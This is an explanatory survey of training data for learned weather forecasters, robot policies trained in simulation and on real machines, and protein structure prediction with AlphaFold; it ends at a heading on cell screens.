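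Learned forecasts are not always more accurate than physical ones. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reports that ECMWF's learned ensemble outperformed its physical one for most variables. But when *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two against station measurements of wind speed 10 m above the ground, the raw physical forecasts were substantially better at every lead time.

### Forecasting from observations alone

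*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, May 2026) describes ObsCast, which uses no physical-model data in training or in forecasting. ObsCast covers land in the contiguous United States and Europe on a grid of about 5 km, and makes hourly forecasts up to 18 hours ahead.

ObsCast first replaces the reanalysis. During training, the researchers hide a station's reading, and a network predicts it from satellite images and nearby stations' readings, all taken within an hour of it. A separate network for rain also uses radar. The trained networks can then fill in the grid cells that have no station, producing complete maps of past weather. Another network learns to predict these maps from the previous six hours of measurements, including balloon and satellite data from a wider area.

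For the United States, Zhao and colleagues trained ObsCast on data from 2018 to 2022 and tested it on the first three days of each month of 2023. They kept about 800 stations out of training. At these stations, ObsCast's maps had smaller errors than the US weather service's hourly analysis, by about 6% for temperature, 3% for dew point, 18% for wind and 32% for humidity.

ObsCast's forecasts were compared with those of three physical models: HRRR, which covers the United States on a 3 km grid, and the global models of ECMWF and the US weather service. ObsCast had the smallest errors in most comparisons, although HRRR predicted temperature slightly better after 14 hours. ObsCast predicted rain better than the physical models for the first four to eight hours. In Europe, it also had smaller errors than the two global models in most cases, but ECMWF's model predicted temperature and dew point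 slightly better in the final hours.

Part of this success may come from removing systematic errors that a statistical correction would also remove. HRRR, for example, tends to overestimate wind, and Zhao and colleagues do not describe correcting the rival forecasts. Still, the second network did not need a physical model's analysis, even where a good one existed. Zhao and colleagues found that training it on the weather service's analysis instead of ObsCast's own maps made its wind and humidity forecasts worse and its temperature forecasts only slightly better.

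ObsCast did much worse than HRRR along the northern edge of the United States at longer lead times, probably because it has no continuous information on weather arriving from Canada. Its forecasts held up well when the researchers withheld half of the stations at random. But in a network of up to 23,000 stations, a missing station usually has others nearby, so the test doesn't show how ObsCast would perform in a region with few stations.

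Global forecasts can't draw on a dense observing network. ECMWF's GraphDOP learns to predict the next 12 hours of satellite and other measurements from the previous 12. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ECMWF's physical model at the same resolution for June 2022, in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. Near the ground, GraphDOP's temperature error started at 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the physical model, and the two errors were equal by day four. GraphDOP's wind forecasts were more accurate for all ten days.

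Higher in the atmosphere, GraphDOP and the physical model were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours. After that, the physical model's errors grew more slowly. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter, which Boucher and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of observations of things like snow.

The US weather service's prototype is further behind. *OCELOT* (Gholoubi, McLaren and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the whole of 2025. Twelve hours ahead, its typical temperature error near the ground was about 3.6 degrees. Repeating the last reading gave an error of more than 6 degrees, but the service's physical model was more accurate than either. *DAWP* (Gong, Fei and colleagues, 2025) forecast satellite readings up to 72 hours ahead and beat other observation-based methods, but did not compare its system with a physical model.

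### Records and unprecedented events

Rare weather is hard to forecast for systems that learn from past weather, because they may have few or no examples of it. In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and three colleagues reported that, compared with physical models, AI forecasting models underestimated how often temperature and wind records would be broken, and by how much.

Wessel and colleagues argue that much of this result comes from comparing different kinds of forecast. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 40 °C and a 70% chance of 34 °C, and the record is 38 °C. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, 35.8 °C, for the same reason that video models blur a bouncing ball. It will never predict a record here, even if it has the probabilities right. A single run of a physical model gives one possible outcome, so it sometimes predicts a record.

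They therefore compared ensembles, using temperatures over land in 2022. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the temperature set a record and 0 if it didn't. WeatherGen is another learned ensemble from Google.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member |
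|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physical model | – | 39–45% |
| The same, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The corrected physical ensemble missed few records partly because it predicted too many, about 1.4 for every record that occurred. WeatherNext 2 predicted almost exactly as many records as occurred.

These figures use ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, and the results depend on this choice. That analysis contains 795,818 record-breaking cases for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the physical ensemble had a better Brier score for records three days ahead than either learned ensemble. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used observations from 5,778 weather stations. Against these, the learned ensembles again did better, by 7% and 10% at three days, though about half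 of the station records were hotter than any of their members predicted.

Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble weather elsewhere in a model's training data. London first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but the training data contained many such days in Spain. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of such examples by retraining FourCastNet, a learned forecaster, without any tropical cyclones of category 3 or above. The retrained model could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently by learning from storms elsewhere. In a later study of Dubai's record rainfall in April 2024, they found that Google's GraphCast had predicted it eight days ahead, and again attributed this to similar storms in other regions.

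A forecasting model can also underestimate strong storms simply because its grid is too coarse to represent a storm's core. AIFS, which has this problem, misjudged the maximum wind by an average of 28.9 knots (54 km/h) across 70 tropical cyclones in 2025, nearly always on the low side, according to *AIFS-TC* (2026). A simple correction cut the average error to 10.8 knots, making the forecasts about as accurate as the official US ones where both were available. The uncorrected forecasts therefore already contained much of the information needed to estimate the maximum wind.

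Physical models also rely on limited evidence about extremes, because modellers adjust their approximations of clouds and turbulence to fit past weather. But their basic equations of motion apply to a storm stronger than any on record. Wessel and colleagues tested only heat and leave open whether learned models can forecast unprecedented cyclones or rainfall.

### How far observation can replace simulation

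Observation has replaced simulation most successfully in forecasts of conditions near the ground, less than a day ahead, over land with many stations. Elsewhere, a physical model still supplies information that the measurements lack or that neural networks have not yet learned to extract from them. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) compares two versions of a system that forecasts satellite images of clouds. One uses only satellite data, and the other also uses winds, temperatures and humidity from ERA5. The second version was better at every lead time, but it beat a physical model only for about the first six hours.

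WeatherNext 3 depends on simulation where weather stations are sparse. When Rasp and colleagues trained it to predict station readings, it made large systematic errors in regions with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They added 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations, with values taken from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational model. This greatly reduced the errors in those regions without making predictions worse at real stations.

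AI systems may be able to learn more of the physics from observations than they currently do. GraphDOP predicts high-altitude winds even in areas with no direct wind measurements, which Boucher and colleagues take as evidence that it has learned how different measured quantities are related. Using the many observations that ERA5 leaves out could also improve the forecast's starting state, where Craig expects the larger gains.

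For now, several groups train on both sources. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) describes a system that learns from reanalysis to keep its forecasts physically consistent and from raw observations to correct the reanalysis. A practical reason to keep physical models, according to Shipway and colleagues, is that a service that relied on observations alone would be more vulnerable to failed instruments, changes in calibration and upgrades to the observing network.

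## Robots trained in simulation and on real machines

Developers of learned weather models could start from decades of reanalysis, but robot developers have no comparable archive. People have folded towels for centuries without recording how hard their fingers pressed, what the cloth felt like or what signals their muscles received. A robot needs such records to learn the task from data.

A typical training example pairs a robot's sensor readings at one moment, such as camera images and joint positions, with the motor commands that came next. In this method, called imitation learning, a network predicts the commands, and the training program adjusts it to bring its predictions closer to the recorded ones. Any passage of existing text can serve as a training example for a language model, but Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that no equivalent public stock exists for robots.

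*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, by the roboticist Goldberg (2025), estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training material of a large model for text and images, while the largest set of recordings from human-steered robots covered about one year. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) put all public robot data at about 20,000 hours, or a little over two years. The comparison assumes that robots need as much data as chatbots, which nobody has established. Robots that already do useful work can collect more data. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years, but from machines that sort and stack packages.

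### What an hour of data costs

The usual way to record commands is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task by remote control. People can also do the task themselves, either with a handheld gripper like the robot's or with their own hands while wearing a camera. The journalist 喻 (2026) reported Chinese market prices for all three methods in *具身数采隐性账本高昂*. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) calculated the costs of teleoperation in North America and of their own simulation system in *PyRUA-DataFarm*.

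| Source | Price per hour | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People steering robots | $73–146 in China; about $290 in North America for labour alone | Images, joint positions and the commands the robot carried out | Usually touch; most places outside the laboratory |
| People with a handheld gripper | $15–29 in China | The gripper's path during real contact | The arm's joint positions; forces, unless the gripper has touch sensors |
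| People wearing a camera | $6–7 in China, plus about as much for processing | Hand movements in many real places | Commands and forces |
| Robots practising alone | No standard price | Commands and their real results, including failures | Tasks whose success the robot's sensors cannot detect |
| Simulation | $107 for the first hour of a task, $81 for each further hour | Exact positions, contacts and commands | Anything the model lacks |

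Some of these prices are rough. Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to estimate the North American figure, which ranged from $190 to $520 depending on the assumptions. Processing can also cost far more than filming. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who put processing at 500 to 700 yuan an hour and filming at 100. At those prices, processed video costs about as much as teleoperation.

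Methods of collecting demonstrations also differ in how much data they yield per hour of work. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports 38 demonstrations per person-hour from teleoperation, which took two people, and 214 per person-hour from one person filming their own hands.

Robots practising on their own have done best at grasping, because a gripper's sensors can show whether it is holding something. *Physical AI* (2026), a book on robot learning, describes QT-Opt, a project in which robots grasped unfamiliar objects 96% of the time after more than 580,000 practice attempts. Adding robots speeds up learning, but not in proportion to their number. In another experiment in the book, one robot took about 174 minutes to reach 80% success, and four robots learning together took 72.

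In the simulation system of Zhang and colleagues, an AI agent rebuilds a real scene from one recording and writes a program that performs the task there. A video model then makes the simulated images look like real footage. The average cost per demonstration, in dollars, is

c(N) = (20.92 + 5.13) / N + 0.80

where N is the number of demonstrations. The bracket is the cost of setting up a task. A hundred demonstrations cost $1.06 each, compared with $1.16 for teleoperation at a Chinese supplier's quoted price and $2.86 in North America. The saving depends on running the video model on rented processors, since a commercial video service would charge $12 to $63 per demonstration.

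### Learning by trial and error in a simulator

Robots can also learn in simulation through reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. A program might create 4,000 virtual copies of a four-legged robot and place them on different kinds of ground. All of them use the same policy, a network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The program adds small random variations to the commands so that the copies try different movements.

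After each step of perhaps a fiftieth of a second, the program calculates a reward. It might add points for moving forward and subtract points for wasting energy or falling. It then adjusts the network's weights so that commands followed by more reward than usual become more likely, and the copies try again. When the reward stops rising, the developers load the network onto a real robot. The quantity they have been maximising is

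J(π; ξ) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ]

Here π is the policy, ξ is the simulator's settings (such as friction and mass), and rₜ is the reward at step t. γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count less. E is the average over chance events.

If 4,000 simulated copies of a robot run at real-time speed for 20 minutes, they collect more than 1,300 hours of practice, which would take one real robot almost eight weeks without a break. *Physical AI* reports that researchers have used this method to train four-legged robots to walk in minutes, with the simulation and the learning running on the same graphics processor.

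A policy may earn its reward by exploiting errors in the simulator. For example, a virtual finger may sink slightly into an object and hold it in a way that no real finger could. Developers can catch some of these cases by repeating successful runs with shorter time steps and discarding movements that no longer work.

### Friction, contact, delay and noise

The sim-to-real gap is the drop in reward when the policy moves to a real machine:

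G = J(π; simulated) − J(π; real)

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the differences between a simulator and reality from the loss of performance they cause when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot. A policy that tolerates those differences may lose little performance, so the simulator does not have to be perfect.

A small error in a simulator's friction coefficient can make a policy fail on a real robot. For example, if two fingers hold a 0.3 kg glass from the sides, each pressing with force F, friction can support at most 2μF, where μ is the friction coefficient. The glass weighs about 2.94 newtons. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, each finger must press with at least 2.94 newtons, and a policy might learn to press with 3.2. If the real glass is slightly wet and μ is 0.4, each finger must press with about 3.7 newtons, so the glass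 slips.

Simulators also simplify contact. Real surfaces deform under pressure and alternate between sticking and slipping, but many simulators let objects touch only at points, or let them overlap slightly. A simulated peg may therefore slide into a tight hole where a real one would jam.

In many simulators, motors produce the commanded force at once. Real motors, electronics and gears respond after a delay, and a weak battery reduces the force available. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 2 cm during a 40-millisecond delay.

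Simulated sensors often have only independent random errors, which a policy can average out over several readings. Real depth cameras fail to measure whole patches of shiny objects, and the same patch may be missing in frame after frame.

One mistake can lead to others because it puts the robot in a situation its training did not cover. Suppose a policy trained by imitation makes a mistake with probability ε at each of a task's T steps while it is in familiar situations. The chance of at least one mistake is roughly Tε, and each mistake may spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps can grow as T²ε. If the policy also trains on an expert's labels of the right actions for situations the policy itself gets into, that number grows only in proportion to T, provided the expert can recover from a mistake without spoiling many more steps.

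### Measuring the machine and varying the simulator

The first remedy is to measure the real robot and tune the simulator to match, which engineers call system identification. They can use Bayes' rule to compare possible simulator settings, so they need measurements whose expected results differ from one setting to another. A grasp that never slips reveals little about sliding friction, so engineers should push objects until they slide. For robot hands, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) includes measurements of how much turning force each motor delivers for a given current.

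Tuning a simulator's parameters cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that stalls while opening a real drawer but opens the simulated one easily. A force-sensing gripper reveals that the real drawer has a soft-close damper and a catch, which the simulated drawer lacks. No friction setting would reproduce them, so the engineers have to add both to the simulation.

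The second remedy, domain randomisation, is to vary the settings at random during training and choose the policy with the highest average reward:

π* = arg max E[J(π; ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Suppose the coefficient of friction, μ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and the glass breaks if a finger presses with more than 4.2 newtons. A policy that always uses the same force does best at 4.2 newtons, which holds the glass whenever μ is at least 0.35, or in 87.5% of the simulated cases. But a real glass with a μ of 0.32 would slip every time, so a policy that does well on average in simulation can still fail on a real machine.

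Measurement narrows the range of friction coefficients the robot has to handle. If tests show that μ lies between 0.45 and 0.55, a grip force of about 3.3 newtons is enough for every case. Alternatively, an adaptive policy can estimate the current conditions from recent movements and adjust its grip.

OpenAI used randomisation extensively in 2019 to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Its program widened the range of each simulator setting whenever the policy coped with the current range. The hand succeeded in six of ten trials with cubes that needed 15 turns, and in two of ten with the hardest cubes, which needed 26. A conventional program chose the turns, and the cube contained sensors.

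### Why flying transfers better than stacking

Aljalbout and colleagues cite drone racing as a success of simulation training. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that their drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They had trained its policy in a simulator that they corrected with measurements from real flights.

Manipulation skills often transfer less well to real robots. *DexSim2Real* (2026) reports that a policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation succeeded at a stacking task 88.5% of the time in simulation but 58.3% of the time on a real robot. Its success rate at picking up and placing an object fell from 93.2% to 71.5%.

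A drone in flight touches nothing, and its controller can correct small errors in thrust many times a second. But when a gripper releases an object slightly off balance, the object may fall before the robot can correct the error. Goldberg adds that manipulation depends on tiny deformations and on friction between microscopically rough surfaces, which are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can cause a robot to drop a glass.

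Failures can also come from a simulation's images. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on the same simulated movements with two kinds of images, for five tasks that included folding a towel and stacking cups. Policies trained on ordinary simulated images with randomly varied colours and lighting succeeded in 26 of 100 trials on real robots. Those trained on images that the video model had made realistic succeeded in 93. In these tasks, most of the gap between simulation and reality came from how the simulation looked.

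Some tasks involving a lot of contact also transfer well. In *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026), a flexible arm grasped objects in 73% of simulated trials and 16 of 21 real ones (76%). For stacking, the full DexSim2Real method, which tunes the randomisation automatically and adds touch sensing, reduced the gap from 30 percentage points to 7.

A low score on a real robot may also reflect a task that is hard in simulation too. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best policy trained in simulation hung a real mug on a rack in one of ten attempts. But the tasks ranked in the same order of difficulty in simulation as on the real robot, so the sim-to-real gap cannot fully explain the low score.

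### How performance grows with hours of data

Many of the largest recent studies use video from head-mounted cameras because comparable amounts of teleoperation data would be expensive. In *EgoScale* (2026), average task completion on real robots rose from 0.30 to 0.71 as the human video used in training grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, a gain of roughly 0.095 for each doubling. At that rate the score would reach a perfect 1 at about 170,000 hours, so the gains must eventually slow. Human video was not enough by itself, since the training also included robot data.

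NVIDIA trained its GR00T 2 model on 403,000 hours of human video and 23,500 hours of teleoperation, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026). By NVIDIA's own measurements, increasing the amount of human video raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%.

Ma and colleagues compared human video with robot recordings directly. They trained one model on up to 5,000 hours of video and another on up to 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both further on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. To give the videos action labels, they estimated the hand movements. For the video-trained model, the prediction error L fell with the number of hours D approximately as

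L = a − b ln D

On unfamiliar tasks, the error of the model trained on people's recordings of themselves fell from 0.0234 with 100 hours of recordings to 0.0204 with 5,000. The error of the model trained on robot recordings stopped falling much sooner. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, because robot datasets repeat similar movements in a few rooms, while people film themselves in kitchens, workshops and gardens.

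Smaller amounts of human video can also be competitive with teleoperation data. *HumanEgo* (2026) reports 95% success after training on 30 minutes of human video and 65% after 30 minutes of teleoperation. In *EgoLoAF* (2026), a humanoid robot had a task score of 73.1 when trained on human video and 74.4 when trained on teleoperation, although the video-trained policy also received information about where to touch objects.

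Variety matters for robot-like data too. *Physical AI* describes a 2025 study that used handheld grippers to collect training data. The trained policies kept improving in new places as the researchers added environments and objects, but extra demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. Four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon to train policies that succeeded about 90% of the time at two tasks in new places.

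For precise work, the amount of data needed can rise very steeply. The book also gives a formula fitted to simulated manipulation tasks:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed success rate, P is the permitted error in position, and c is the finest precision the whole system can reach. The constants m and n depend on the task. If n is 0 and a permitted error 2 mm above c requires 100 demonstrations, a permitted error 1 mm above c requires 10,000. A wrist camera can lower c, so it may help more than thousands of extra demonstrations.

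Most of these curves are based on few real trials. A robot that succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts has a measured success rate of 70%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. That range is too wide to show which growth formula the robot's performance follows.

### Mixing real and simulated data

Developers often train on both kinds of data by minimising a weighted sum of the errors:

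L = w × L(simulated) + (1 − w) × L(real)

*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) found that simulated data helped even when they differed noticeably from the real data. Adding simulated data improved real-world performance by an average of 38% across tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid.

*Physical AI* also describes a study of robots pushing objects across a table, which found larger gains when real data were scarce. Simulated data then raised success two- to sevenfold, but the gains levelled off unless the researchers also added real data. Improving the simulator's physics helped more than improving its images, whereas Zhang and colleagues' result suggests the opposite for their task. A modest visual difference between simulated and real images even helped, probably because it let the policy apply the right physics to each.

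Adding real demonstrations to simulated ones does not always improve a robot's performance. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), policies trained on 100 real and 400 simulated demonstrations completed 28 of 60 trials on a humanoid. When the number of simulated demonstrations was raised to 800, they completed 32. On the task used to compare mixed and simulated-only training, 800 simulated demonstrations alone did better than either mixture. *Zero-HLM* suggests that differences between real and simulated images may be responsible.

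The number of simulated examples needed to replace a real one depends on the task. In four tasks with closely matched real and simulated set-ups, fewer than 1,600 simulated examples did as well as 200 real ones, according to *Physical AI*. At that rate, simulated examples save money only if each costs less than about an eighth as much as a real one.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies on simulated demonstrations alone. These policies succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of teleoperated demonstrations, a difference that could be partly chance. Under coloured lights and with an unfamiliar tablecloth, the simulation-trained policies scored 87 and the others 46. The teleoperated demonstrations all showed one scene, while the simulated ones included different table surfaces and lighting. More varied teleoperated demonstrations might close much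 of this gap, but someone would have to rearrange the scene each time.

### Video models as simulators

Researchers can train a video model to predict what a robot's camera would show after each command, instead of programming the physics. The policy receives the generated frame and issues its next command, and the model generates the following frame. A second model then classifies the video as a success or a failure. Developers can use this method to test a policy without a robot, but the video model can get the physics wrong in the ways described earlier.

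Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that a world model used as a simulator ranked policies in the same order as real tests. It reproduced the robot arm's movements well, but the objects the arm touched less accurately. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, measured a correlation of 0.989 between their simulator's scores and real results.

A high correlation shows that policies with better simulated scores also do better in reality, but not that the simulated scores are accurate. A simulator that added ten percentage points to every policy's real success rate would still have a correlation of 1. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that policies scored slightly higher in the video model than on real robots, possibly because people mostly record successful demonstrations, so a video model is trained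 on few slips and collisions and tends to predict success.

The tests also began from situations like those in the video model's training data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits the simulator's errors. This matters most when developers train policies inside the video model, since training favours whatever earns a high score there.

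Real data can improve such training. In VLAW, researchers first refine the video model with recordings of a real robot, then use the attempts it generates to train the policy. *Physical AI* reports that this raised success on a real robot by 39.2 percentage points. This method also did better than training the policy directly on the successful recordings, so the video model helped.

Developers can also use a few real trials to correct a simulator's scores. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. The developers repeat 50 of them on the robot, which succeeds in 66%, while the simulator gave 78% for the same 50. The corrected estimate is

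80% + (66% − 78%) = 68%

Researchers using SureSim, a method of this kind, needed 20–25% fewer real trials to reach about the same precision. The correction applies only to the policy and conditions they tested, so a new policy needs new trials on the real machine.

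## Protein structures and cell screens as training data

Robot developers have no large archive of past experiments, but structural biologists have been building one since the early 1970s. The Protein Data Bank stores the measured positions of the atoms in proteins. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) counted 234,092 structures in it up to March 2025. RCSB PDB, the American centre that manages the archive, estimates on its *Impact* page that replacing it would cost more than $20 billion, at about $100,000 per structure.

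AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learned from these structures to predict a protein's shape from its gene. Biologists hope to repeat that success with cell screens, in which they switch genes off or add drugs and measure how thousands of cells respond. The screens produce huge amounts of data, but models trained on them often predict the results of new experiments no better than very simple formulas.

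### How researchers measure a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually several hundred long, made from 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Proteins are too small to see under an ordinary microscope, so researchers find most of their shapes by X-ray crystallography. They put the protein's gene into bacteria or other cells, which produce the protein. The researchers then purify the protein and grow it into a crystal of regularly arranged copies. An X-ray beam passing through the crystal makes a pattern of spots on a detector.

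Each spot comes from a wave with a strength |F| and a phase φ, which describes where the wave's peaks fall. Together, the waves give the density of electrons at any position x in the crystal's repeating unit:

ρ(x) = (1/V) Σ |F| cos(2πh·x − φ)

V is the volume of the unit, h is a set of three whole numbers that labels a spot, and the sum runs over all spots. The density is highest near the atoms. But the detector records only the strength of each wave, not its phase. Researchers usually estimate the phases by molecular replacement. They take the known shape of a similar protein, calculate the phases it would produce, and adjust the shape until it fits the measured spots. They keep some spots out of the fitting and use them to check the result.

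Cryo-electron microscopy, the other main method, does not require crystallizing the protein. Researchers freeze many copies of it in a thin film of ice and combine hundreds of thousands of images, each from a different angle, into a three-dimensional map.

Determining a protein's structure can take months or years, and many attempts fail. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, report that the Protein Structure Initiative, a large American programme, determined the structures of fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins. The archive therefore over-represents proteins that are easy to produce and crystallise, or that matter to medicine.

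### How AlphaFold 2 learned to predict shapes

Reading a gene is far cheaper than measuring a protein's structure. Every three letters of a gene's DNA code specify one amino acid, so the gene gives the protein's whole amino acid sequence. Databases hold the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins, but fewer than 0.1% of these proteins have a measured structure.

The sequences contain clues to the shape. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein, one with a positive charge and the other with a negative one. If a mutation reverses the first charge, the two repel each other, and the protein may not fold properly until another mutation reverses the second. Organisms with a broken protein tend to leave fewer descendants, so the two positions change together across species. The information that one position gives about the other is

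I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where p(a, b) is the share of species with amino acid a at the first position and b at the second. If half the species have the original pair and half have the reversed pair, the result is 1 bit. If the positions vary independently, it is 0.

Two positions in a protein can show correlated mutations without touching. Closely related species share mutations inherited from the same ancestor, and two positions may also vary together because both touch a third. Training on measured structures lets a network learn which patterns of correlation indicate real contacts.

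To predict a protein's structure, AlphaFold 2 lines up the protein's sequence with related sequences from other species, and can also use the measured structure of a related protein. The network repeatedly refines its estimates of how far apart the amino acids are and how they are oriented, then outputs their positions and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. DeepMind trained it on measured structures released before May 2018, and on its own most confident predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had measured.

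Since 1994, a regular competition called CASP has tested such predictions against structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Its main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 Å of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. Winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 nearly 90 in 2020, about the score that the judges consider equal to an experiment.

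The computing used to train AlphaFold 2 cost far less than the data. The blogger couteiral estimates in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that training took about 50,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices. In 2017, shortly before the cutoff date for the training data, an economic analysis estimated that replacing the Protein Data Bank would cost $12 billion, or 150,000 times as much.

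Protein structure prediction suited machine learning for several reasons. Many proteins fold into much the same shape every time, so measurements of a protein made decades apart are comparable. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit their structures in the archive before publishing, which gave developers a consistent set of data. CASP gave developers a fair test of their methods. Related sequences, which are inexpensive to obtain, provided extra evidence about nearly every protein.

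AlphaFold 2 is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. It also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but many proteins change shape when they bind a drug or another protein. In a comparison of about 100 predictions with experiments, cited by Hill and Stein, about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. Berkeley Lab, some of whose scientists took part in the comparison, describes the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" that still need experimental confirmation.

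### Did AlphaFold replace laboratory work?

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's predicted structures for about 365,000 proteins, and a year later it had covered more than 200 million. Hill and Stein found no sign that laboratories responded by measuring fewer structures. They analysed 61,638 structures deposited from 2017 to early 2024, leaving out near-duplicates and coronavirus proteins, and found that the number per quarter hardly changed. By the end of that period, more than 60% of new deposits used data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. The count can't show what would have happened without AlphaFold. Hill and Stein also note that structural biologists may simply want to keep doing the work they are trained for.

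AlphaFold changed how crystallographers work. Before its release, they used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points more often when somebody had already measured the structure of a similar protein than when nobody had. By early 2024 the difference was below 10 points. When they used the method on a protein with no measured relative, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

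Mohnen and Gans found that deposits of experimental structures rose more after 2021 for proteins that AlphaFold had predicted more completely. They followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025 and calculated the share of each one that AlphaFold had predicted with reasonable confidence. They then compared proteins with high and low shares, allowing for differences such as protein length and earlier research interest. Going from no confident coverage to full coverage raised total deposits by 41% and further structures of already measured proteins by 64%. Most proteins have high coverage, so it is more realistic to compare the top and bottom quarters, which differed by 14% and 21%.

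These estimates compare proteins with one another, so they don't contradict the flat total. They also depend on the adjustments. In the raw data, deposits rose most for the proteins that AlphaFold predicts worst. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to the spread of cryo-electron microscopy, which suits large proteins and those in cell membranes. Their method tries to remove the effect of that spread.

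The study found no increase in first structures of previously unmeasured proteins. It estimated a 31% fall, but a check on earlier years suggested that part of the decline had started before AlphaFold. New structures more often showed a known protein in a new shape or bound to another molecule, and less often showed an entirely new fold. This shift matters because later models will learn from these structures. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, so it benefits from more structures of bound proteins, but a model that has to predict unfamiliar folds needs structures with new folds.

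*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion from 245,396 structures. Before AlphaFold 2, the share of structures that were of novel proteins was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins whose structures it predicted with high confidence. But researchers who study unfamiliar proteins have more reason to use AlphaFold, so the link with citations is weak evidence that AlphaFold caused the change.

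Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Sun and colleagues count a protein as novel if nobody had measured a protein that shares at least 70% of its sequence. By that definition, a protein whose closest measured relative shares half its sequence is novel, but Mohnen and Gans would still place it fairly near existing knowledge. They also found more first structures among proteins at about that distance, and the decline in their data was among proteins less similar to any already measured.

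Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, estimate that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 deposit 45–49% more structures than other structural biologists. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the methods and analysis. The study matched researchers on their earlier careers, but Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. This could explain some of the gap, and why the total stayed flat even though AlphaFold users deposited so many more structures.

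The effect on other biology is clearer. Hill and Stein compared about 503,000 proteins that had no measured structure in 2021 with about 44,000 that already had one and so gained little from a prediction. After 2021, research papers on the unmeasured proteins rose by 16–25% relative to papers on the measured ones. On the broadest count, recorded papers fell for both groups, by about 29% for the unmeasured proteins and 39% for the measured ones, perhaps partly because curators take time to add recent papers.

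One of the papers was about how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. AlphaFold predicted the shape of Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction nobody knew. The biochemist Andrea Pauli and her colleagues then proposed that the protein joins two other sperm proteins to recognise the egg, and ran further experiments to confirm this.

Hill and Stein found no such shift in early drug testing, but their estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%. Before testing drugs on a protein, researchers also need evidence that it plays a part in a disease, and the protein's shape alone doesn't provide that evidence.

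### What a cell screen measures

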